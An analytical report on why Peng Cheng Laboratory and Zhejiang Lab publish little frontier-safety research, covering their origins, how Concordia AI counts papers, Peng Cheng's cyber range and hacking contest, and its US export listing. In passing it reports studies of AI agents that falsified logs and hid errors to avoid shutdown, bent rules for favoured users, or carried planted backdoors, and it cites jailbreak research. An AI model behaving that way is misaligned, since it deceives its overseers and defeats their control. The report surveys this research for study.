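# Why Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab publish little frontier-safety research

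## The two laboratories and what counts as frontier-safety research

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou are large, state-funded Chinese research institutes for computing, networks and artificial intelligence (AI). Both date from 2017 and now have their own computing power and AI models. Neither stands out in surveys of Chinese research on the severe harm that very capable AI systems might cause, although Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed, does. Any explanation has to start with the two institutes' purposes, the level of government that backs each one, and what counts as research on such harm.

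### How the laboratories began

Zhejiang's provincial government created Zhejiang Lab on 21 August 2017 with the notice *关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017). The province, Zhejiang University and the internet company Alibaba jointly funded it. The university and Alibaba were to be the laboratory's two "cores", joined by other universities and firms. The laboratory opened on 6 September in Hangzhou's Artificial Intelligence Town, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang sets up new AI research lab* (2017).

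The province gave Zhejiang Lab five research directions: future network computing, general-purpose AI, information security, sensing and interconnection, and intelligent manufacturing. The laboratory's recruitment notice for 2020, *之江实验室 2020校园招聘公告*, listed its main directions as intelligent sensing, computing, networks and systems, in support of national security, the digital economy and social governance. A job advertisement a year later (Zhejiang Lab, 2021) added AI as a separate field. Neither list included information security. Recruitment texts are weak evidence that work on information security stopped, but they suggest that the laboratory could change its agenda within a few years, so the 2017 mandate alone cannot explain what its researchers do today.

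In July 2023 Zhejiang province appointed Wang Jian director of Zhejiang Lab. Yicai Global's *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director* put the lab's staff at 2,200 and described Wang as a cloud computing expert who had worked at Microsoft Research Asia.

Peng Cheng Laboratory began four months after Zhejiang Lab. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported for a Guangdong news site that the province launched its first four provincial laboratories on 22 December 2017. Shenzhen's was the Guangdong provincial laboratory for cyberspace science and technology, which later took the name Peng Cheng, a literary name for the city. The Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology hosted it. Guangzhou Daily (2017) listed partners including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the telecommunications manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, the internet company Tencent and a state aerospace group.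 *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, gives 2018 as the founding year and the governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen as the founders. The later date may refer to the formal set-up that followed the launch.

Networks have stayed at the centre of Peng Cheng Laboratory's work. A recruitment text from before 2023 listed its main fields as network communications, cyberspace and "network intelligence", which tied AI to networks. In January 2026, Guangdong's governor reviewed the province's science in the Guangdong Provincial Government's *Report on the Work of the Guangdong Government* (2026). The achievement the governor credited to Peng Cheng was a set of breakthroughs in advanced communications.

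The computer scientist Gao Wen was director of Peng Cheng Laboratory at the last dated public mention, a ceremony on 29 April 2025 that its host, Tianyi Cloud, described in *中国电信天翼云携手鹏城实验室成立算力网实验室助推科技强国建设* (2025). It is unconfirmed whether Gao and Wang both still hold their posts in late 2026.

### Provincial, national and "new-type"

Chinese officials use "laboratory" for both single research groups and institutes with thousands of staff. A national laboratory belongs to the top tier of the research system and receives its tasks from the central government. A provincial laboratory is an institute that a province founds and mainly pays for, often with a city, a university or a company.

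*Researches on Construction System and Relevant Suggestions of Provincial Laboratories in China* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) traces the provincial laboratories to a 2017 central plan for a new generation of national laboratories. Richer provinces responded by building their own candidates, which officials call a "reserve team" for the national tier. Zhejiang Lab was the first. By September 2022 China had more than 100 provincial laboratories, which were meant to serve national strategy, especially where China depends on foreign technology, and to help their provinces' industries.

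Both laboratories are officially labelled "new-type research and development institutions". The label is not a legal form, and an institute in either tier can carry it. Ordinary public research institutes in China have an administrative rank and a fixed quota of permanent posts. Song and colleagues explain that new-type institutions have neither and can hire more freely, often by sharing staff with universities. Zhejiang Lab has described its legal form as a public institution directly under the province with mixed ownership, the first of its kind in China. Shared staff complicate any count of a laboratory's research, because a professor with two employers may list both on a paper that the university group wrote.

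Zhejiang Lab is fairly clearly a provincial laboratory. Its founding notice set the goal of winning national-laboratory status in network information, but Song and colleagues still listed it as provincial in September 2022, and no known official text since then records a promotion. It also has a role in the province's own system, since Zhejiang gave it a part in founding four more laboratories in 2020, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou to build four major labs* (2020).

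Peng Cheng's status is less clear. Song and colleagues also listed it as provincial in 2022. But the laboratory's recruitment text describes it as "approved by the central authorities" and charged with national strategic tasks, and MERICS discusses it as part of the national laboratory system. In a February 2026 work report, published in the Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市人民政府公报* (2026), Shenzhen's mayor named it as the leading example of the "national strategic science and technology forces" in the city.

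Some of this official language is weaker evidence of national standing than it seems. The recruitment text describes a research base that makes breakthroughs, leads its field and serves as a platform for others, wording taken from the central government's definition of a national laboratory. Zhejiang used the same wording in 2017 for a laboratory that was plainly provincial, and the Guangdong Provincial Government used it for its leading provincial laboratories in its science plan for 2021 to 2025. That plan also applies the term "strategic force" to provincial laboratories. It mentions national laboratories that Beijing had already approved in Guangdong, but its section on them does not name them. Central approval is the strongest sign of national standing and makes it likely, but the formal title remains unconfirmed.

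If Beijing sets a large part of Peng Cheng's tasks, the reasons for the lab's research choices may be in unpublished central plans. Zhejiang Lab's agenda should be easier to trace, through provincial documents.

### What the term covers

Frontier-safety research is technical work on severe risks from the most capable AI models. It includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. It also covers the misuse of models for weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. A Chinese example is OpenEval, a set of tests from Tianjin University that checks language models for signs of power-seeking, among other things.

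That example comes from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The survey's scope is close to the definition above but somewhat wider, since it also includes watermarks for AI-generated text and deepfake detection. Concordia AI counts work on large general-purpose models and on narrow models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It leaves out research on smaller models and acknowledges that this excludes many papers relevant to safety. A laboratory could therefore publish for years on the reliability of small image classifiers and hardly appear in such a survey.

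AI security, which means protecting AI systems, their data and their networks from attack, is the field closest to frontier safety and the easiest to confuse with it. Research on how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) is AI security. Frontier safety includes research on whether that model could help a novice break into a power company's network, because the model would then be a source of the harm. Some work belongs to both fields. For example, Concordia AI's frontier-safety category includes studies of how well frontier models withstand inputs designed to trick them, since such inputs can also switch off a model's safeguards. The overlap matters for Peng Cheng, which runs a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attack and defence) and has a large body of work on network security.

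Content control is also distinct from frontier safety. In China, a developer must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before a public launch. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and propaganda, the regulator's 2025 standards for this process require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and guard against 31 kinds of risk, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Some of the 31 also appear in international standards. But a method that keeps a model from discussing Taiwan's democratisation does not keep it from designing a toxin, even if engineers use similar training techniques for both. Papers on content control therefore count as frontier-safety research only if they also address severe harms such as toxin design.

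Research ethics concerns how scientists and companies ought to behave on matters such as consent, privacy, fairness and the treatment of people in experiments. MERICS calls Peng Cheng an important voice in China's AI governance and gives brain-computer interfaces as an example. Such work can be valuable without being technical research on the most capable models.

### One word for safety and security

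These distinctions are harder to see in Chinese because *anquan* (安全) means both safety (preventing harm by a system) and security (protecting a system from attack). Concordia AI translates 人工智能安全 as "AI safety/security" when the context leaves the meaning open.

The ambiguity of *anquan* affects how people interpret a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Its title, 人工智能安全承诺 ("AI *anquan* commitments"), could refer to preventing harm by AI or to protecting AI systems from hackers. The official English version uses "AI safety and security". Even people who have read the full text disagree about what it means. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville objected that 10 of the signatories had also helped to draft the regulator's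 standards, and that the pledge probably reflects the political meaning of *anquan* in those standards. Colville's caution about the word is fair, but it does not refute Singer, because a company can screen its chatbot for political content and also test it for dangerous capabilities.

The word *anquan* is also ambiguous in Zhejiang Lab's founding notice. The province wanted the laboratory's technology to have "high *anquan*", among other qualities. The research directions that follow include information security, so the phrase more likely means protection from attack. Neither this phrase nor the word *anquan* in the title of a project or research centre is enough to show frontier-safety work. Identifying such work requires looking at what the researchers tested, on which models, and against what kind of harm.

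### The question and the candidate explanations

Lack of means is not an obvious answer. Peng Cheng's researchers wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues based in Europe between 2017 and 2022, by MERICS's count, so the laboratory had both the staff and the foreign contacts to take up a new research topic. Yet few papers on severe AI risk have come from either institute, and neither the laboratories nor their funders are known to have published a reason. Any explanation is therefore an inference. Five are worth testing:

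- The laboratories' missions direct them to networks, computing infrastructure and scientific applications, and frontier safety lies outside those tasks.
- Funders pay for results they can measure, such as working systems and patents, and seldom ask for research on severe AI risk.
- Security work absorbs the people and money that might otherwise go to safety, and satisfies officials who ask for *anquan*.
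- The scientists in charge do not regard severe AI risk as urgent, or do not think that their own institute should study it.
- Universities and other institutes already do this research, so the two laboratories leave it to them.

Several of these explanations could be true together, but each would leave different evidence. If the leaders' views were decisive, their writings should show little concern about dangerous AI. If the way funders measure results were decisive, even worried leaders would produce little safety research, and research contracts would show what they had to deliver instead. The founding documents of 2017 are not enough to support the mission explanation, because they predate the large language models that made frontier safety a research field in China.

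There is some national evidence for a division of labour. Concordia AI's 2024 survey found 11 key research groups in the field, most of them at universities and most in Beijing or Shanghai. In September 2025 a joint laboratory specialising in generative AI "safety and development" also opened in Shenzhen, near the Hong Kong border, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* (2025). It may take on work that Peng Cheng could have done, but it opened too late to explain why Peng Cheng published little frontier-safety research before then.

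## How much the two laboratories publish on frontier safety

The view that Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab publish little on frontier safety rests mostly on counts by Concordia AI, which uses a database of Chinese papers that starts in April 2023 to identify the field's leading groups. The counts are good evidence for that purpose, but much weaker evidence of how many papers a particular institute contributed to.

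### How Concordia AI counts

The database includes papers and preprints (papers posted before formal review) that study a frontier model and to which Chinese authors made a substantial contribution. *The State of AI Safety in China* set the threshold for general-purpose models at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama 2, which excluded the older GPT-3.

Concordia AI sorts the papers that qualify by research direction:

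- Alignment covers attempts to control what an AI system is inclined to do. ByteDance's Responsible AI team, for instance, worked on "unlearning", which removes unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a trained model.
- Robustness is resistance to outside interference. Researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour, in AI agents that shop online or use software tools. Many of the attacks worked.
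- Systemic safety takes in wider dangers such as cyberattacks and the misuse of science. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test of whether models assist with chemical misuse.
- Monitoring includes tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A Peking University group could read from a model's internal activity what it represented other people as believing.

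The database leaves out AI security and autonomous weapons.

To find the leading groups, Concordia AI looks at the last two or three names on each paper. These "anchor authors" probably guided the work. It calls a group "key" if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three frontier-safety papers.

The three-paper rule measures concentration more than volume, although three papers is a low threshold for a large institute. If ten senior scientists at one laboratory each guided two different safety papers, with no overlap, the laboratory would have 20 papers and no key group. A university team with a single professor and three papers would make the list. Absence from the list therefore shows that Concordia AI found no senior researcher at an institute who had made frontier safety a regular subject, but the institute may still have published safety papers.

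### A field that grew about tenfold

Concordia AI found an average of 6 papers a month over the first seven months of its database and nearly 15 a month over the next six. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2025), put the average for all of 2024 at 18 a month. The rate was steady during that year, and Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off.

By November 2025 the database held more than 700 papers, according to a later issue of the newsletter, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The earlier averages imply roughly 280 papers up to the end of 2024, which leaves more than 400 for the first eleven months of 2025, or nearly 40 a month. That estimate fits the monthly figures in Concordia AI's next full report, announced in its *AI Safety in China* on 14 July 2026. The report counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026,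 according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers a month | Key groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | 13, under a looser rule | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| All of 2024 | 18 | 24 by December | Concordia AI |
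| June 2025 | About 36 | No figure | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 in the July 2026 report | EconoTimes |

An American podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), used the database's website to reach a similar figure, 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. Its host asked two AI models to estimate the output of the United States or the English-speaking world, and their estimates ranged from 50 to a few hundred. The comparison is very rough, but it suggests that the Chinese field is no longer tiny.

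The number of key groups is harder to interpret than the number of papers. It more than doubled between May and December 2024 while monthly output held steady. Concordia AI thought more researchers might be making frontier safety their main subject. If papers from earlier months still count, part of the rise could also come from more people reaching three papers as time passes. After 2024, monthly output roughly tripled, but the list grew only from 24 groups to 28. Established groups may have written most of the extra papers, or Concordia AI may have tightened its rule for listing groups again, as it did between 2023 and 2024.

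In 2023, a Chinese institute could have had no frontier-safety papers simply because hardly anyone in the country wrote them. By 2026 the subject was established, so the two laboratories, like any institute with thousands of staff, would need another reason to stay out of it.

### Where the two laboratories stand in the lists

The survey's text names ten of the 11 key groups of May 2024, and none of the ten was at Peng Cheng Laboratory or Zhejiang Lab. Tsinghua, Peking and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities had two each, and Fudan University had one. The other three were at ByteDance, Microsoft Research Asia and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

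The eleventh was probably a university group as well. The survey's technical section describes about two dozen notable papers, and two university teams outside the ten, one at Tianjin and one at Tsinghua, each wrote two of them. Neither Peng Cheng nor Zhejiang Lab is credited with any, so either team is more likely to be the eleventh than either laboratory. Location doesn't explain the laboratories' absence, since the section mentions a paper on deepfakes with authors from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus.

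Later lists are less informative because the published summaries give totals without names. Most of the groups added during 2024 were at universities, and the number of company laboratories rose from two to five. Of the 28 groups in the July 2026 report, 20 were at universities, leaving eight at companies, state-backed institutes and elsewhere. If five of those were still company laboratories, about three remain, and Shanghai AI Laboratory very likely accounts for at least one. Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab could be among the few others, but neither is confirmed to be on the list.

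The same report lists Shanghai AI Laboratory as a co-author of about one paper in ten. If that share held in April 2026, the laboratory co-authored five or six papers that month, about as many as Concordia AI found in all of China in an average month of 2023.

### What a sample of recent papers shows

No one is known to have published a list of safety papers by either laboratory's staff. The nearest substitute is a sample of 12 recent technical papers that the newsletter picked out in spring 2026, five of them from a surge of work on the security of AI agents. The newsletter listed the institutions behind 11 of the 12. Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to four, and neither Peng Cheng nor Zhejiang Lab was listed.

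Twelve papers are too few to measure anyone's output, and the newsletter's editors chose them for interest, not to represent the field. Five entries end in "et al." and one gives no institution, so staff from either laboratory could have worked on up to half of the papers without being listed. The sample does show the range of institutions that now lead such work, and two of the papers are directly relevant to Peng Cheng.

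Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned operator China Mobile wrote *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*. They gave AI agents tasks that could be completed only by doing something malicious, and recorded whether the agents stopped or went ahead. Eight of the ten frontier models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. The researchers identified two main triggers. Agents that expected a shutdown would falsify logs and hide errors to keep running, and agents that served a particular person or group would bend the rules in their favour. Models with stronger reasoning didn't behave better, because although they deceived less, they broke the rules openly and justified doing so.

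A telecommunications university and a telephone company produced this frontier-safety research on loss of control, so working on networks evidently doesn't prevent an institution from studying dangerous AI. If Peng Cheng's mission explains its small output, the reason must be what its leaders and funders asked its staff to work on, rather than its field.

The other relevant paper came from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. It combines unlearning with a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Military researchers can evidently publish on this subject. Some of Peng Cheng's work may still be secret, but closeness to the state does not fully explain why so little is public.

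Similarly, *AI Safety in China #26* lists some of the technical responses to OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in China early in 2026 and alarmed the cybersecurity authorities, but none from Peng Cheng. Tsinghua University and the financial technology company Ant Group proposed a security framework, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an audit tool. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-backed think tank, worked with researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities to disclose a flaw and supply a patch. Finding flaws in networked software is close to what Peng Cheng does on its cyber range, but the list is a selection and may have left out the laboratory's work.

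### How a second affiliation changes the count

Many scientists at new-type institutions also work at a university, and how a survey counts them can decide whether an institute appears in it. For example, Concordia AI merged two Tsinghua groups in the 2024 edition of its list after finding that one professor, Huang Minlie, had led the relevant work at both. It also removed five of the 13 groups on its October 2023 list and added four, so the merger brought the total to 11 instead of 12.

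Both of Huang's groups were at Tsinghua, so the university lost only one line in a table. The effect would be larger for a professor with posts at Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab. A hypothetical professor might be an anchor author on three papers and list both employers on each. Zhejiang Lab would then have one key group if Concordia AI counted every listed affiliation, but none if it assigned the group to the university, even though the research would be the same.

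Zhejiang Lab has a similar name to Zhejiang University, which helped to found it. Two of the 12 papers in the spring 2026 sample list the university first, and both concern how to keep a model safe after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A reader who confused the two institutions would wrongly credit these papers to the laboratory. However, both entries end in "et al.", so counting only the first institution would miss any contribution by the laboratory's staff.

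Shanghai AI Laboratory's score depends on how credit for joint papers is assigned, even though the affiliations on its four papers in the sample are clear. It is the only institution named on two of them, is listed first on one with ByteDance, and is listed third on the other, after Zhejiang and Sun Yat-sen universities. It scores four if every institution named gets full credit, three if only the first does, and two if only single-institution papers count. Dividing each paper equally among its institutions gives at most 2.8.

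The figure of one paper in ten for Shanghai includes co-authored papers, the most generous of these methods, while the list of key groups uses a strict one. Comparing Shanghai's figure with the absence of Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab from that list would be unfair. A fair comparison would count every paper with an author from either laboratory, then separately count those that its own staff guided. Readers can explore the papers and groups on Concordia AI's website, so someone could attempt this, but the published accounts of the July 2026 report give a share only for Shanghai.

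### Two checks that do not depend on counting papers

Another test of the premise is which Chinese institutions do the work of an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States set up government bodies under that name in 2023 to test advanced models. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 review by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), looked for Chinese organisations doing similar work and includes CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is unconfirmed whether the review also considered Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab, so it doesn't prove that they were absent.

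According to IAPS, Shanghai AI Laboratory mainly exists to support Chinese industry and make technical breakthroughs. Safety was not its stated focus, but it did relevant safety work anyway. A mission statement that leaves out frontier safety, as those of Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab do, is therefore a poor predictor of whether an institute will publish on it.

Local governments also set up laboratories dedicated to AI safety and governance, in Shanghai in July 2024 and in Beijing that September. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI mentioned no equivalent in Shenzhen or Hangzhou. It also found that at least three government-backed research institutions had published tests of frontier safety, but didn't name them.

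The other check is membership of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that a group of leading Chinese institutions launched it at the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025. It is unconfirmed whether Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab was a founding member.

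Membership in CnAISDA would be weak evidence of safety research in any case, because an institute could join for diplomatic reasons and do none, or do a good deal without joining. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that motivation in China to deal with catastrophic risks may be limited.

### What the counts miss

Concordia AI excludes research on smaller models, which is the largest known omission. Interpretability made up a very small share of the papers in 2024, partly because much of that research used models below the frontier.

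Concordia AI's count of technical papers also leaves out reports. CAICT published one on the safety of large models in September 2024 and three more in December that discussed chemical and biological misuse or loss of control. Concordia AI covered these in its section on expert opinion, and it treated a 90-page report on AI agents from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, as governance. Scientists at either laboratory could have helped write such Chinese-language reports or standards without adding to the count.

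The two laboratories may do classified safety research that does not appear in the public record. Peng Cheng probably receives tasks from the central government, and some of these could involve testing dangerous AI and reporting the results only to officials. Zhejiang Lab answers mainly to its province, so it is less likely to do secret work on that scale. There is no direct evidence about secret work at either laboratory, and an explanation that relied on it would be impossible to test.

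These omissions could all make the laboratories' work look smaller than it is, but they apply to other institutions too, and Shanghai AI Laboratory still stands out. The premise that the two laboratories publish little frontier-safety research therefore holds in a limited form. Neither Peng Cheng Laboratory nor Zhejiang Lab is known to lead a significant body of public research on frontier safety, but the number of papers their staff have contributed to is unknown.

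## Peng Cheng's cyber range and its work on network security

Peng Cheng Laboratory's work on network security includes a well-known cyber range and a national hacking contest held on it. Skills in breaking into and testing systems are also useful for frontier-safety research, so this work could have given the laboratory a head start. It could also have taken up the people and attention that frontier safety would have needed.

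### What the range simulates

A cyber range consists mostly of virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software on a larger computer. Some ranges include real industrial hardware, because the computers that control a factory or a power station are hard to imitate accurately in software.

*Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built cyber ranges or were building them. The survey examined five with links to the military or the security services, including Peng Cheng's and one at Zhejiang Lab. Peng Cheng had ranges for industrial control systems, smart cars, cybersecurity development and AI. It worked with a national automotive research centre in Tianjin on the car range, and Qi An Xin, a large Chinese cybersecurity company, won the contract to build the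 AI range.

The purpose of the AI range is unclear. It could be used to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, or to train AI tools that attack and defend networks. Cary describes the laboratory's research as applying AI to cybersecurity, which fits the second purpose better.

Zou, Hu and colleagues (2024), four members of the laboratory's New Networks department, reviewed Chinese and foreign cyber ranges in *网络靶场研究现状与展望* ("Cyber ranges: survey and perspective"). They wrote that ranges let people study security techniques and hold exercises without endangering live networks, and that they make research cheaper and faster. One of the laboratory's "major key project" grants paid for the review, so ranges were probably still a priority several years after the first one opened.

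### Fang Binxing's part

MERICS credits Fang Binxing with creating the range. Fang is a computer scientist known as the father of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites in China. He began research on defences against computer viruses in 1989 and moved into intrusion detection in the late 1990s, according to City University of Macau's *Academician Fang Binxing*. In 2016, the year before Guangdong launched Peng Cheng Laboratory, Fang and several colleagues published a review of cyber range technology. One of those colleagues, Jia Yan, also co-wrote the laboratory's 2024 review.

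The Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Fang Binxing* (2023) names Fang as director of the New Networks department. Fang was then also a senior chief scientist at China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group that Cary lists as one of the laboratory's partners. Whether Fang still runs the department in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

A department head with Fang's career would naturally recruit people who know networks. But Fang has also written about the dangers of AI itself, and so was at least aware of the subject.

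### The Pengcheng Cup

The Pengcheng Cup contest first opened registration in November 2018, and its fifth edition reached the finals in January 2026. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, whose team won the Hong Kong and Macau regional final, reported that 513 teams entered from more than 300 universities, companies and research institutes. Of these, 78 advanced to the national finals. Nearly 1,600 people took part, according to a promotional item on the news site Huanqiu (2026) about Venustech, a security company that built the contest's simulated financial network.

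The Cup runs on a "federated" range, in which several organisations link their own ranges and each supplies a scenario. City University of Macau, which hosted the regional final, said the scenarios came from more than 20 kinds of infrastructure, including energy, finance, transport and water. Teams broke into the simulated networks to capture "flags", hidden data that proves a break-in succeeded. They then wrote reports on the weaknesses they had found.

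The Cup is not especially large by Chinese standards. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted between 45 and 56 hacking contests a year in China over a three-year period. One contest, run by the Ministry of Public Security, drew more than 35,000 participants in a single year. The Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are among the state bodies that sponsor such contests, but neither is a named organiser of the Cup. Its named organisers are Peng Cheng Laboratory and three professional forums. The University of Macau's *講者簡介 Speaker Profile* lists Fang as the head of alliances with almost the same names as two of these forums, and they may be the same bodies.

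The laboratory has been fairly open about its contests. CTFtime's *Peng Cheng* (2022), an entry in an international calendar of hacking contests, advertised in English a joint event with Macau that took registrations through a Google form. Public contests are one use of the range, but they give little indication of who uses it between contests.

### Documented partners and suspected military use

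Peng Cheng's website listed 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 companies as partners when Cary examined it. They included the military's National University of Defense Technology and a key laboratory for defence science. Also listed was Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which had made an agreement in 2017 with the PLA's Strategic Support Force, then the branch for cyber and space operations, to develop "new combat forces". Other partners included Peking University and HiSense, which makes televisions and refrigerators. The list doesn't show what each partner does with the laboratory or whether it has used the range.

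The claim that the PLA uses the range to practise attacks is an inference. Cary's argument relies heavily on Li Jianhua, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University professor who is associated with Peng Cheng and runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory that studies the use of AI for both attack and defence. In 2018 Li published an article on the value of ranges that can quickly recreate a network, and Cary points out that such copies help attackers to plan. Cary concluded from Li's involvement, the range's technical capabilities and the military partners that the PLA "may" use the range to practise offensive operations. The survey's summary of the laboratory makes the stronger claim that state hacking teams will "likely" use the range. Neither version identifies a particular exercise or military unit.

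In 2025, MERICS wrote that the PLA is believed to practise offensive operations on the range, but did not say who believes this. The wording is close to Cary's, so the profile may repeat the same inference and should not count as separate confirmation. MERICS adds that Fang has called for China to use AI to make cyberattacks more adaptable, secret and effective, and argues that this makes purely defensive work less likely. Fang's statement is good evidence of what a leading figure at the laboratory wanted, but weaker evidence of what happens on the range.

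Neither the laboratory nor Chinese officials are known to have replied to these suspicions. The purposes listed in the 2024 review (research, exercises and testing) neither confirm nor rule them out, because the same simulated power station can help engineers practise protecting a real one or soldiers practise attacking it.

### The American listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, put Peng Cheng Laboratory on its Entity List on 6 January 2025. The list names organisations that the US government has reason to believe act, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. The bureau's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 13 organisations, 11 of them Chinese.

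The notice gives the same reasons for listing Peng Cheng and six other organisations, most of which specialise in optics. It accuses the seven of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation. It also says they have ties to activities such as developing hypersonic weapons and modelling the damage that weapons cause, and otherwise support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. It does not say which of the seven did what. The reasons do not mention hacking, AI or the cyber range, so the listing does not officially confirm Cary's inference.

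Anyone who wants to send the laboratory an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. The rules cover software and technical know-how as well as goods such as chips. Peng Cheng depended less on American chips than many AI laboratories did, because its main AI supercomputer used Huawei hardware and it had begun to run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Chinese chips. The listing could still make it harder for the laboratory to obtain foreign software, instruments and spare parts.

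The listing affects foreign collaboration less directly. It does not forbid foreign scientists to write papers with Peng Cheng's staff, and US export rules do not cover published research. But an American partner would need a licence to share unpublished software or technical data that the rules cover, and some universities avoid listed institutions as a precaution. MERICS's count of joint papers with colleagues based in Europe stops in 2022, so it can't show whether collaboration fell after the listing.

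The listing came too late to be the original cause of the small output. Concordia AI credited none of the notable frontier-safety papers in its May 2024 survey to Peng Cheng, about eight months before the listing. The listing may have discouraged foreign partners who would have brought the subject to the laboratory in 2025 or 2026, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### AI for network security

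The laboratory's researchers continued to publish on network security after the listing. In August 2025 the city of Baoding hosted a conference on data science in cyberspace under the name of the IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States. The table of contents (IEEE, 2025) lists 87 papers, 23 of which have at least one author from Peng Cheng.

| Main subject, judged from the title | Papers with a Peng Cheng author |
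|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software, or working out how network protocols function | 7 |
| Detecting intrusions or classifying network traffic | 7 |
| Protecting infrastructure such as power grids and internet routing | 4 |
| Other subjects, including attacks on AI models | 5 |

Many of the papers apply AI to familiar security problems. *Huntrace* uses a graph neural network, a type of AI that learns from connections between things, to find hackers who stay hidden in a system for a long time. It looks for them in provenance graphs, records of how programs, files and network connections have affected one another. An intruder can make each step look harmless, but the pattern of connections may still be suspicious.

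*A Cascading Failure Simulation Framework for Cyber Physical Systems Based on Cyber Ranges* examines how a failure in one part of a system that joins computers to physical equipment spreads to other parts. Zou Xing and Hu Ning, specialists at the range who also co-wrote the 2024 review, worked on it with colleagues at the laboratory and at Jiangnan University.

Six of the 23 papers mention large language models in their titles. Three discuss using the models to find software flaws, and a fourth reviews how they have changed phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money. A fifth surveys retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before it answers.

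The sixth, *Large Language Model Jailbreak Based on Stylistic Rewriting*, is the closest to frontier safety. Its title describes a way to get past a language model's defences by changing the style of a request. Hu Ning, one of its four authors, also works on the cyber range. If the experiments used a frontier model, the paper could qualify for Concordia AI's database under robustness. Hu is among the last three authors and might count as an anchor author. If both hold, two more such papers would make Hu's team a "key" group.

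The figure of 23 overstates how much of this research took place at the laboratory. Eight of the papers are linked to it only through Lu Hui, who also lists posts at Guangzhou University and Quanzhou Normal University. Only three have a first author from Peng Cheng, but one of them is the jailbreak study; the others are the cascading-failure paper and a study of domain names. All 23 have only Chinese co-authors, but this is unsurprising at a conference in China, so it doesn't show that the listing drove foreign researchers away.

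### Whether a security background helps or hinders

The skills needed for the Pengcheng Cup are close to those needed for some frontier-safety tests. To test whether a model could help attack a water company, an evaluator can give it a simulated network and count the flags it captures. AI developers and government institutes outside China already test models this way. A range is also a sensible place to study an AI agent that might behave badly, because it keeps the damage off live networks, which is the reason Zou, Hu and colleagues give for building ranges. Peng Cheng therefore needed little new equipment to begin such tests, at least for cyberattacks. Its range would be less useful for questions about biological weapons or about whether a model deceives its developers.

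Expertise in network security can also lead researchers to look for danger outside the system, because the field usually assumes an outside attacker and a system worth protecting. China's national cybersecurity programme, for example, has called for proposals on how to keep power and police networks running during intense attacks by another state. Frontier-safety researchers more often worry about the model itself, so the two fields can draw different conclusions from the same ability. A security researcher who gets a language model to find flaws in software has built a useful tool, while a frontier-safety researcher would also ask who else could use the model and whether it might exploit a flaw without permission. Of the six Peng Cheng papers on language models, three are about tools of this kind, and none has a title that suggests a test for loss of control.

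This difference in outlook probably affects what people at the laboratory study, but it does not prevent them from changing subject. Fang is a former president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, whose researchers helped to write *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, the study of misbehaving AI agents. Hu's jailbreak paper shows that staff at Peng Cheng can also change subject, at least in part. Hiring people for their knowledge of networks may have delayed work on alignment, which requires experience in training large models, but it does less to explain the lack of published tests of AI hacking.

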